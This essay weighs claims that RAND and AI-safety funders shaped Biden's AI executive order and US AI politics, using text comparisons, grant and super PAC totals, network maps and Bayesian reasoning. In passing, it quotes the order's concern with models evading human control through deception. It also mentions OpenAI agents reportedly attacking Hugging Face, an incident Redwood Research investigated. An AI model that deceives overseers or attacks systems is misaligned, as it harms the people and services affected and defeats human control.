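- July: Researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a paper on regulating advanced models, and the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. It added that it was already developing an executive order.
- 19 September: Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for one of them.
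- 30 October: Biden signed the order.

RAND passes the hoop test easily. The dates also help assess a common accusation about money. In March, Matheny recommended tracking AI hardware. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in April and $10 million for biosecurity research in May. The grants may have paid for the later work, but they did not give him the idea, unless he was already trying to please a donor.

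Alstott testified 41 days before the order, but this is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because White House staff had been working on the order since at least July. If RAND was exchanging drafts with them over the summer, Alstott could have taken the 10^26 figure from the White House and repeated it to the Senate. Alstott and Matheny had also both worked in Biden's White House, and may have brought some of the ideas with them when they left.

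### Comparing the text

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. Anyone can check this, because both texts are public.

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | What the order did | An earlier source for the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters must report to the government, have good cybersecurity and know who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters; cloud providers are to report foreign customers' large training runs; no security standard for clusters | Trump's order of January 2021 on foreign cloud customers |
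| Developers above 10^26 operations must follow security procedures | Developers above 10^26 describe the security they have | Possibly the July 2023 paper |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back | The companies' July 2023 commitments on testing |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None in the reporting section | The companies' July 2023 commitments on sharing information |
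| Sellers of synthetic genes must know their customers | A framework that includes customer screening; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Federal health department guidance of 2010 |
| Sellers must screen sequences above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length given | The 2010 guidance |

Cruz counted shared subjects as adopted recommendations. The order adopted none of the six recommendations in full. It comes close to what Alstott wanted on reporting clusters and on gene synthesis, includes a much weaker version of his independent assessment, and has nothing in section 4.2 like his safe harbour. His assessment would have worked like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, with tests before, during and after training, whereas the order only asked developers for information.

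The absence of licensing from the order is only weak evidence against RAND's influence, and it doesn't show that the White House rejected RAND's advice. A president can demand reports under the Defense Production Act but would probably need Congress to create a system of approvals, so officials who fully agreed with Alstott's testimony might still have written section 4.2 as it stands.

The order and the testimony both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is the best publicly available textual evidence of RAND's influence. However, Alstott himself described that figure as several times larger than any previous AI system. Someone who wanted a round number that covered the next generation of models but exempted existing ones would probably have chosen 10^26 without help.

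The cluster thresholds don't match. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so the order's limit of 10^20 was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or perhaps half that with less precise arithmetic. If the cluster clause came from RAND, either RAND's private figure was different from its public one or somebody in government raised it five- or tenfold. Alstott's testimony mentions neither the 10^23 threshold for biological models nor the Defense Production Act, so the sources of those ideas are also unidentified. A dated draft containing any of these details would be far more useful to an evaluator than another source saying that RAND was influential.

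### Other people with the same ideas

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed registration and reporting for developers of the most capable models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and none listed RAND as an employer. The paper suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold. But a version dated 7 November 2023 came out eight days after the executive order, so an evaluator has to find the figure in the July version before treating the paper as an earlier source.

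The same caution applies to a more striking match. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists the same three in the same order, ending with evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrase is so unusual that two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen it independently. Alstott's testimony also mentions biological and cyber weapons, but its wording isn't close. If the July version of the paper has the phrase, the paper is a more likely source of the definition than the testimony.

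RAND's unpublished drafts could have borrowed from the paper too, so the match doesn't rule RAND out. Whether the match supports an influence claim depends on which actor the claim names. The authors thanked Muehlhauser and Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark of Anthropic for feedback. An evaluator might conclude that people in or near the AI safety community supplied part of the definition, but still not know whether RAND did. Some of the authors also worked for companies that the order would regulate.

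Other phrases in the definition are much weaker evidence of influence. The order describes a model "trained on broad data" that generally uses self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from unlabelled data. Stanford researchers had defined foundation models in nearly those words in 2021, and many others in the field had copied the wording by 2023.

Officials also had their own sources. Until NIST wrote testing guidelines, the order required companies to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real events, and self-replication. The seven companies' commitments to the White House in July covered the same four subjects in the same sequence. The clause on cloud customers cites Trump's order of 19 January 2021, which had already directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers. A 2022 Commerce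 Department rule had defined a supercomputer by its theoretical maximum capacity, much as the order defined a reportable cluster. In these places the administration seems mostly to have reused its own earlier material, although RAND could have recommended that.

### Alstott's licensing proposal

The proposal that Alstott emailed in April is the most detailed lead in Politico's first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He wanted Congress to require licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. In the same email, he made his claim about the 40 congressional staffers and wrote that the proposal was "not a RAND report". RAND confirmed the email's contents, which establishes that the proposal existed and that Alstott made the claim about the staffers.

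He is the only source for the number 40, and none of the staffers has confirmed receiving the document. He was writing to people at other policy groups, and wide circulation would look good to them. The claim would also be true if he had only attached the file to 40 emails. An evaluator could ask the offices that worked on AI in early 2023, although they have no duty to release anything.

Even if all 40 read the proposal closely, they worked in Congress, and White House staff wrote the order. The proposal is relevant to the order only if Alstott also sent a version to the White House, or if its minor provisions, perhaps on reporting or thresholds, went into the drafts that Politico described. Its main idea did not get into the order. The proposal is better evidence of where Congress's interest in licensing came from.

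### The people who would know

Buchanan advised the White House on AI while officials were writing the order, so he is one of the people best placed to explain it. He told the Washington Examiner in 2026 that he had broken no legal or ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden" and his senior staff. That reply is about whom he served, and he could have answered only to the president and still copied a paragraph from RAND into the order, as officials routinely do with outside advice.

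An official's account would be most credible if it included details that reflected badly on the official or that somebody could check, such as which provisions RAND sent and what the staff changed. Cruz asked RAND for the same information in his letter of 13 September 2024, which gave it two weeks to explain its role in detail and name everyone there who had worked on the order. A full answer, with the drafts attached, would settle more than all the press coverage. Cruz wanted the answer so he could attack RAND and the administration, but the documents would have been just as useful to anyone trying to show that RAND's role was minor.

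The missing drafts are the largest gap in the evidence. The White House's own text from before it heard from RAND would be almost as useful, because nobody can measure what RAND changed without it.

### The House Science Committee's letter

Some coverage treated a letter from Congress as further evidence of RAND's influence. On 14 December 2023 Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. Four subcommittee leaders also signed, according to Valerie Foushee's office in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), so three signers came from each party. The signers wanted details of how the institute would award money to outside organisations and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency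 in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). Data & Society later cited the letter for the view that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity.

Two weeks later, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a story about one think tank. The article mentioned RAND's recently reported part in the executive order and then the lawmakers' concern, so a reader could easily suppose that the first had caused the second. But the members sent their letter the day before Politico reported on RAND and the order. They may have heard the same things privately, or worried about RAND for other reasons.

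The letter is good evidence that senior members of both parties had doubts about how NIST would choose whom to fund. It is almost no evidence about who wrote the order, which Biden had signed 45 days earlier. The letter also came from only six members, so "Congress" in DailyAI's headline is an overstatement.

### How far the record goes

The record firmly supports the claim of access, as Matheny's boast, RAND's concession and Politico's reporting all agree on it. RAND's recommendations probably also influenced some of the wording of section 4, because RAND conceded that it recommended provisions and had published similar ideas before the order. Confidence in this second judgement is moderate, since no published document ties a particular sentence to RAND, and the one distinctive phrase anybody can trace leads first to a paper by other people.

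No available evidence shows that RAND's part was decisive. Most of the ideas in section 4 had at least one other source, several of them inside the government, and White House staff were working on the order before Alstott testified. RAND may have made the thresholds more precise or the gene synthesis clauses stronger. It may also be that its drafts saved officials a few weeks of work and changed very little.

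President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another that told officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so whatever RAND gained in section 4 was in force for less than 15 months. The 10^26 threshold lasted longer, and California used it in SB 53. An evaluator studying lasting effects might do better to trace the threshold instead of the order, starting with the July 2023 version of Anderljung and colleagues' paper.

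## What funding totals and network maps do and do not show

Tracing the origin of a single clause takes a long time and often ends in doubt, as it did with RAND. People who accuse the AI safety community of capturing policy therefore often point to a large sum of money or a diagram of who has worked with whom. Much of the information in these is accurate, but a grant total is evidence that funders could pay for influence, and a diagram is evidence that people could coordinate. To show that the money or the connections changed a law, an evaluator still needs to know what the money paid for, whether anyone has spent it yet, and what resources the other side had.

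### The "$1 billion"

In November 2025, David Sacks complained about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors were Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX.

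In a post saved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt started with two earlier summaries of public data, which had reached $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, so she added it to each and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million, a cryptocurrency gift that Buterin made in 2021, accounts for more than half of the lower estimate. Both estimates therefore combine grants that funders had paid out with a gift that one institute could spend over many years. If the institute passes some of it on, and somebody also counts the recipients' income, the same dollars are counted twice.

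Weiss-Blatt had a good reason to add the gift, because leaving out the field's largest donation would understate what the field has to spend. The $1 billion figure seems fair as a rough estimate of those resources, but Sacks used it as an estimate of "propaganda money" that had turned Americans against AI. Work to study or reduce the risk includes laboratory research. In November 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that OpenAI later asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Grant records list that money under technical safety, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Paying for experiments is different from paying for a publicity campaign, even though Redwood's findings might well alarm a senator.

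### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published a much larger figure. The executive summary of its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of EA donors and people connected to Anthropic that had "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. About 86 per cent of the total had therefore been pledged but not yet given.

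The pledged part matches the $37.8 billion that Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had calculated the month before. Transformer started from a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. The founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, so Transformer put each pledge at $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven. Without rounding, the total is $38.3 billion. Two people working independently would be unlikely to round the same way, so Bull Moose probably took the number from Transformer, or both took it from somebody else.

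Transformer presented the pledge's value as an estimate that would hold only if Forbes was right and Anthropic went public at that valuation. It added that if many of the donors gave through organisations such as GiveWell and Coefficient, much of the money might go to causes unrelated to AI, such as bed nets and malaria medicine. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti described the pledge as "another $40 billion in their fight to manipulate American public opinion".

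Of the $5.9 billion already deployed, $3.9 billion appears to be the total of all grants Coefficient had ever made, for any purpose. Buzzetti, the group's president, wrote that the whole sum had gone to support Democrats and left-wing causes. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, wrote that recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020 "tend to be politically non-partisan". That description deserves some weight because a conservative site had little reason to be generous.

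The figures for political donations are also unclear. According to the summary, 99.8 per cent of the whole donor class's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. The press release gives the same percentage for Anthropic's founders, board and employees alone. These groups are so different that it would be a surprising coincidence if both figures were right. The donor class includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix who sits on Anthropic's board. Both were major Democratic donors before Anthropic existed, so adding up their political gifts tells us very little about AI.

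### How much of it was for AI policy

Coefficient gives most of its money to causes other than AI policy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 and was a major force in global public health and animal welfare. About half of that money, $1 billion, is allocated to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Coefficient called this allocation a one-off surge, according to TNW. The other half has to cover farm animals, scientific research, technical AI safety and AI policy.

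To find the share that went to AI policy, an evaluator has to sort each grant by purpose. Adding up three items that critics often cite gives a quick lower limit. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start the think tank that Matheny founded, and gave RAND $5.5 million for AI work in April 2023. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million from 2022 to 2024. Together these come to about $72 million, or slightly under 2 per cent of the $3.9 billion.

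The real amount is higher, because this total leaves out later grants to the same organisations and many smaller grants to others. Even if it were five times higher, more than 90% of the money would have gone elsewhere. But a small share of a large fortune can still be a lot of money for a small field, and $72 million is enough to pay many think tank salaries.

Sorting the grants involves judgement. Open Philanthropy's $10 million for biosecurity at RAND isn't an AI grant, but it may have paid people who worked on the gene synthesis clauses of Biden's AI order. A general support grant can pay for a report on chips or for rent. Estimates of the total also differ. InfluenceWatch puts Coefficient's giving at a little over $4 billion by February 2026, and Smith puts it at $7 billion by September. At $2 billion a year, Coefficient couldn't have given away the difference in seven months, so the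 two must be counting different things. The Bull Moose Project's figure for Coefficient is, if anything, low, but the project was wrong to treat the whole amount as political.

### Who gains from the totals, and what their authors get right

According to Wikiwand's *Bull Moose Project*, the group is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Its report complains about dark money, but the group can keep its own funding private. It has also asked candidates to refuse donations from Big Tech and pushed for antitrust action against Apple, so it isn't a straightforward ally of the technology industry.

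The industry could still use the report. A New York Post column, reposted on Bubbles, paired the Bull Moose totals with a quotation from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. By April 2026, Sacks also had a more direct interest, having recently launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Roytburg doesn't say who pays for Weiss-Blatt's work, which a reader would want to know.

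Weiss-Blatt argues that the ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement, and on funding she has a strong case. In a post that Transformer quotes, Coefficient acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". The admission partly served Coefficient's interest, because the post was an appeal for other funders to join in, but it matches what the critics say.

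The personal links are also real. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

### What the other side spent

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to an analysis by Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, cited in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Like the Bull Moose total, this figure includes money that wasn't spent on AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, antitrust and children's safety. Companies that make only AI spend much less. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times what it had spent a year earlier, and OpenAI spent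 $1.02 million.

Much more money went into the midterm elections. According to the same article, AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-June. Later counts differ because each covers a different set of groups. The highest is CNBC's, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) gives another count, from the tracker PaidForPolitics. The Intercept counted only the two biggest networks, Leading the Future and Public First. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported The Intercept's figure for the primaries, and the Arabic news site Arab48 reported The Intercept's figure for the months after them.

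| Count | Up to | Groups wanting lighter or uniform national rules | Groups wanting stricter rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in WUWM | Mid-June | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | $43.3 million |
| CNBC, in UA.News | 20 October | $34 million | $39 million | $78.5 million |
| PaidForPolitics, in UA.News | Late October | $36 million | $25.6 million | $61.6 million |
| The Intercept, in HR NEWS and Arab48 | Late October | | | $59.2 million |

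The counts agree fairly well on industry spending but differ by more than $13 million on the other side. Part of the gap may come from the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to UA.News, CNBC found that one Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him. But Arab48 reports that The Intercept counted $21.3 million in total spending for and against Bores. Think Big, a committee in the Leading the Future network, spent $8.3 million of that against him, which leaves at most $13 million from all his supporters.

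Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending, puts the same committee at about $3.5 million. The larger figure matches what both sides together had spent on Bores by mid-June, so someone may have attributed the total for all the committees to this one. Using White's number lowers CNBC's count for the stricter side to about $27 million, close to the PaidForPolitics figure.

On any of these counts, both sides had substantial funding, and neither was tiny compared with the other. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First Action $80 million, including $40 million from Anthropic. Accusers and insiders alike can count that $40 million as safety community money only if they count Anthropic as part of the community. Both networks were small relative to the $3.1 billion that outside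 groups spent on House and Senate races.

#### What the election money bought

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39, so Leading the Future could fairly say that a candidate it opposed had lost. But White's tracker lists $7.6 million in outside support for Lasher, none of it identified as AI money, and WUWM thought before the vote that the advertising had mostly made Bores better known. The margin was small enough that Think Big could have made the difference, but so could several other factors.

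Win rates are even less informative, because a group can collect many victories by backing safe candidates. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Leading the Future reserved most of its money for people already expected to win, and that most of the candidates it backed in competitive midterm races lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports mixed results for Public First too. Several Republicans backed by the group lost, and it did better with Democrats.

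White told WUWM that super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If she is right, a committee could have a lot of influence while losing most of its races, because legislators would drop bills to avoid becoming the next target. That influence is hard to measure, but we would also expect candidates to go quiet about regulating AI. The Intercept's reporter instead found general-election candidates competing to look more committed to AI safety, so any intimidation had limited effect in 2026.

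### The donors Public First Action does not name

Public First Action's unnamed donors drew the most detailed criticism of the safety side's election money. When Transformer reported that these donors had put at least $5.5 million into the group's super PACs, no other AI nonprofit that keeps its donors private was passing money to super PACs. Leading the Future disclosed every donor to its main super PAC, but it also funds Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

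Public First Action's stated top priority is accountability and transparency. Its largest named individual donor, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 directly to one of the PACs. He told Transformer that routing money through such a nonprofit "seems pretty standard", which is true in Washington. But evaluators still cannot tell whether the hidden donors are AI safety researchers, Anthropic shareholders or people with some other interest in the rules. The safety side's disclosed funding may therefore be incomplete, as Weiss-Blatt said of the earlier totals.

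### What political scientists find about money and outcomes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) suggests that how much each side spends is a poor guide to who wins. The study examined 98 policy issues in Washington and found that 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

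Earlier research often started from famous cases of influence, which are unrepresentative because failed campaigns are rarely written about. To avoid this, between 1999 and 2002 Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had handled. They followed each issue for about four years, interviewed 315 people and identified 214 "sides", or sets of people who wanted the same outcome whether or not they worked together. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 main advocates were government officials. Defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success.

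These findings give a rough starting probability that a side gets its way. If policy changed on about 40 per cent of the 98 issues, it changed on roughly 39. On those 98 issues, 133 sides were classed as wanting change. If each change satisfied exactly one of them, 29 per cent got what they wanted. Some changes must have satisfied more than one side and others nobody fully, so a reasonable starting figure is about one in three over four years. For a side defending existing policy, it is nearer 60 per cent. Any one group's contribution to its side's success will usually be much smaller than these figures.

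A group's baseline chance of success depends on whether it wants to change policy or keep it. A group that wants Congress to license AI developers is asking for change, so it starts with about a one in three chance. In the dispute over whether a federal law should override state AI laws, the safety side is defending current policy. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, while Public First wants states to keep the power to make their own rules. If a safety group claims credit when Congress leaves the state laws alone, evaluators should note that this result was more likely than not before the group did anything.

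The study also bears on the claim that the safety community changed how lawmakers think about AI. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), only four of the 98 issues were reframed at all during the study. A group that says it made Congress see AI as a threat to survival is claiming a rare kind of change, and should have correspondingly good evidence.

Money can affect policy even when spending and outcomes are only weakly correlated. Groups tend to spend most when they are in danger of losing, which hides the effect of their spending, and two well-funded sides can cancel each other out. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) used the second point to reconcile Baumgartner's results with those of the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups affect which policies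 pass. A later study of three state legislatures, *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, cites several papers in which lobbying changed legislators' behaviour or final policy.

Baumgartner's explanation is that existing policy already reflects what wealthy interests won in the past. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," he says in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*. This may not fit AI well, because there was little AI law for anyone to have won. But the lack of law suits companies that don't want to be regulated, so the industry may still have started with the advantage of defending the status quo.

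A review from the Cato Institute sums up the finding that money does not bring victory but does assure a place in Washington politics. So, on the four levels of influence, a funding total is decent evidence of presence, some evidence of access, and very weak evidence that a law came out differently.

### Why a small field always looks like a network

Network maps use personal ties as evidence, but they usually lack an estimate of how many ties to expect. The AI safety field is small and its members change jobs often. AI Watch, a database of positions in the field, lists the researcher Paul Christiano at ten organisations, including OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley.

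A network map can connect practically everyone in a field even if nobody has coordinated anything. Suppose a field has 200 people and 30 organisations, and each person has worked at three of the organisations, chosen at random. By chance alone, 28 per cent of all pairs have an employer in common. Two people who don't are linked, on average, by about 11 others who have shared an employer with each of them, so the map can connect practically anyone to anyone in two steps. Real careers are less random, and people who agree tend to work in the same places, so a real map will have tighter clusters even without any plan behind them.

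The AI safety community drew part of the map that critics use. A commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, a post introducing a directory for people who want to join or fund the field, noted that Weiss-Blatt's newsletter had used the map. The map's 16 categories include advocacy and governance but also blogs, podcasts and career support, so a count of its entries will overstate the size of the field's policy operation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, similarly objected to Roytburg that the groups on the map share language without necessarily coordinating.

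People on a network map are sometimes openly at odds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Any map of the field would put PauseAI and Coefficient close together, and a line between them would look the same whether it represented a grant or a dispute.

To learn something from a map, an evaluator needs a second one, drawn by the same rules around a comparable group. The obvious choice is the other side of the midterms:

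- Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and together with OpenAI's president it supplied most of Leading the Future's money.
- OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).
- Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, used to speak for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which it is modelled.
- Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House, where he worked on AI policy.

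Four lines are enough to connect a company, its investor, a super PAC and the president's staff. If both maps are equally dense, density can't distinguish capture from ordinary lobbying. The networks might still differ in other ways, such as how many of the ties involve paying somebody's salary in government, or how often linked groups take the same position when their interests diverge. The ties among the organisers of the July 2026 letter, which a later section examines, need the same comparison.

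For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture by AI companies. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academics and seven the capture of the media. Critics accuse Open Philanthropy's network of using much the same channels, but they fear a different result. The experts worried mainly that rules would be absent, too weak or tilted towards some goals over others, whereas Sacks and his allies fear too many rules.

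The study has the weakness that Wolfinger found in Hunter's work on Atlanta. Seventeen people described who they thought had influence and how, but the researchers did not trace a decision to check whether they were right. The study is better evidence than a map of ties in one respect, because the interviewees described ways of exerting influence that other researchers could look for. But it no more proves that industry has captured AI policy than Weiss-Blatt's map proves that the safety community has.

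Industry and the safety community justify their presence in the same way. In Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, Leamer of Build American AI called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at arm's length. Horizon's case for placing fellows also rests on government's shortage of technical expertise. The shortage is probably real, as Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argued in the same article, and it makes officials dependent on whoever offers help. An evaluator could test for this dependence in one committee by listing everyone who briefed it on a bill, who paid each of them, and which of their suggestions the staff used.

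## Weighing a motivated claim with probabilities

Grant totals, network maps and hostile articles rarely settle who shaped a law, so an evaluator has to judge how far each of them should change their mind. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, is a way to do that. It uses odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves (0.25 divided by 1.25 is 20 per cent). The rule is:

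> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evaluator considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

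### What a motive changes

An accuser's motive makes it more likely that they would have said the same thing even if it were false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 but doesn't refute the accusation. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise researchers to record testimony as "source S stated X" rather than as X. The researcher then asks how likely that source would be to state X if it were true and if it were false.

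In an invented case, a lobbyist for a company that dislikes a new bill says a think tank supplied the wording of one clause. Every figure in this case is an assumption. The evaluator starts with a 20 per cent probability that the claim is true, because even a whole side of a policy debate in Washington gets the change it seeks only about one time in three, and a single group gets its wording into a bill less often.

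Suppose a retired clerk with no stake in the bill had made the accusation. The evaluator might think she would make it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 9, which raises the chance that the accusation is true from 20 per cent to 69. The lobbyist would also make it 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but perhaps 60 per cent if it were false, since a false accusation would help his client too. His ratio is 1.5, which raises the chance only to 27 per cent. If he would be equally likely to accuse the think tank either way, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

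His motive can't take the figure below 20 per cent, so an evaluator shouldn't become more confident that nothing happened just because the accuser is biased. But a surprisingly mild accusation can be evidence against a more serious one. If a hostile reporter spends months investigating a fellowship and alleges only that its fellows had desks in Senate offices, he probably found nothing stronger, and that should lower the odds that a fellow wrote a bill.

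### An accusation, a boast and a denial

Suppose someone then leaks a recording of the think tank's director telling her staff that the clause was their work, and her press office denies it.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The lobbyist's accusation | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
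| The director's boast to her staff | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.125 | 53% |
| The press office's denial | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 1.007 | 50% |

The boast has a higher likelihood ratio than the accusation because some of her staff worked on the bill and would notice if she had made it up. She still had a reason to flatter them, so the ratio is much lower than the clerk's. The denial hardly changes the estimate, because a press office would deny a true accusation almost as readily as a false one. The evaluator gets the same answer whichever of the three comes first.

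Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the others alone, gives these final probabilities:

| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 17% | 40% | 73% |
| Ratio for the boast | 1 | 25% | 6 | 67% |
| Ratio for the accusation | 1 | 40% | 3 | 67% |
| Ratio for the denial | 0.5 | 36% | 1 | 53% |

The starting probability matters most here, followed by the boast. The rule multiplies the prior odds by each ratio, so halving the prior odds has the same effect as halving any ratio. The prior matters more only because the evaluator is less sure of it. Moving it from 5 to 40 per cent raises the odds nearly thirteenfold, while the highest plausible ratio for the denial is twice the lowest. Ten more hostile articles would therefore help the evaluator less than learning how often such think tanks get their wording into similar bills,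 or whether the sponsor had already written a similar clause.

The low value for the accusation is also quite realistic. If the lobbyist made the accusation only because he had heard the recording, it adds no evidence beyond the recording, and the answer is 40 per cent instead of 50.

### One report told six times

Suppose six news outlets, rather than one lobbyist, make the accusation, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If each found the story separately, the evaluator can multiply the six ratios to get about 11.4, which raises the probability from 20 per cent to 74. If five of them repeated the first, the probability rises only to 27 per cent, the same as after one report, because an outlet that copies would have copied a false story as readily as a true one. If those five also did a little checking, worth a ratio of perhaps 1.1 each, the probability is 38 per cent.

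When evaluators combine evidence, each ratio has to account for what they already know. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher in December what a newspaper reported in May. The informant may have read the newspaper, so the two accounts together deserve less weight than two separate discoveries would.

Bordelon's 2023 Politico article on Horizon had at least five retellings:

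- On the day it came out, TYT (2023), a left-wing online news show, spent ten minutes on it and read parts of it aloud.
- The next day Miguel (2023), in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, summarised it for The New American, a right-wing magazine. He credited Politico but turned a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety into $5.2 billion, which is more than the $3.9 billion that the Bull Moose Project counted for all the funder's grants ever. He also concluded that the funder was following an "authoritarian playbook".
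- Naked Capitalism's *Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) put "infiltrates" in the headline.
- In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told readers that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Bordelon had written that they "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing bills. Her newsletter left out all the denials that he had printed.
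- The Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder left-wing and wrote that the fellows were working to shift attention to existential risk. Bordelon had written only that they were tied to a network that did so. The outlet did add some evidence of its own, on Moskovitz and Tuna's political donations.

These five outlets disagree about most of American politics, but their agreement on this story adds little confirmation because they had all read the same article. Agreement between opponents is useful when each knows something separately. None of the five added evidence that a fellow had changed a bill, so the likelihood ratio for each on that claim is about 1.

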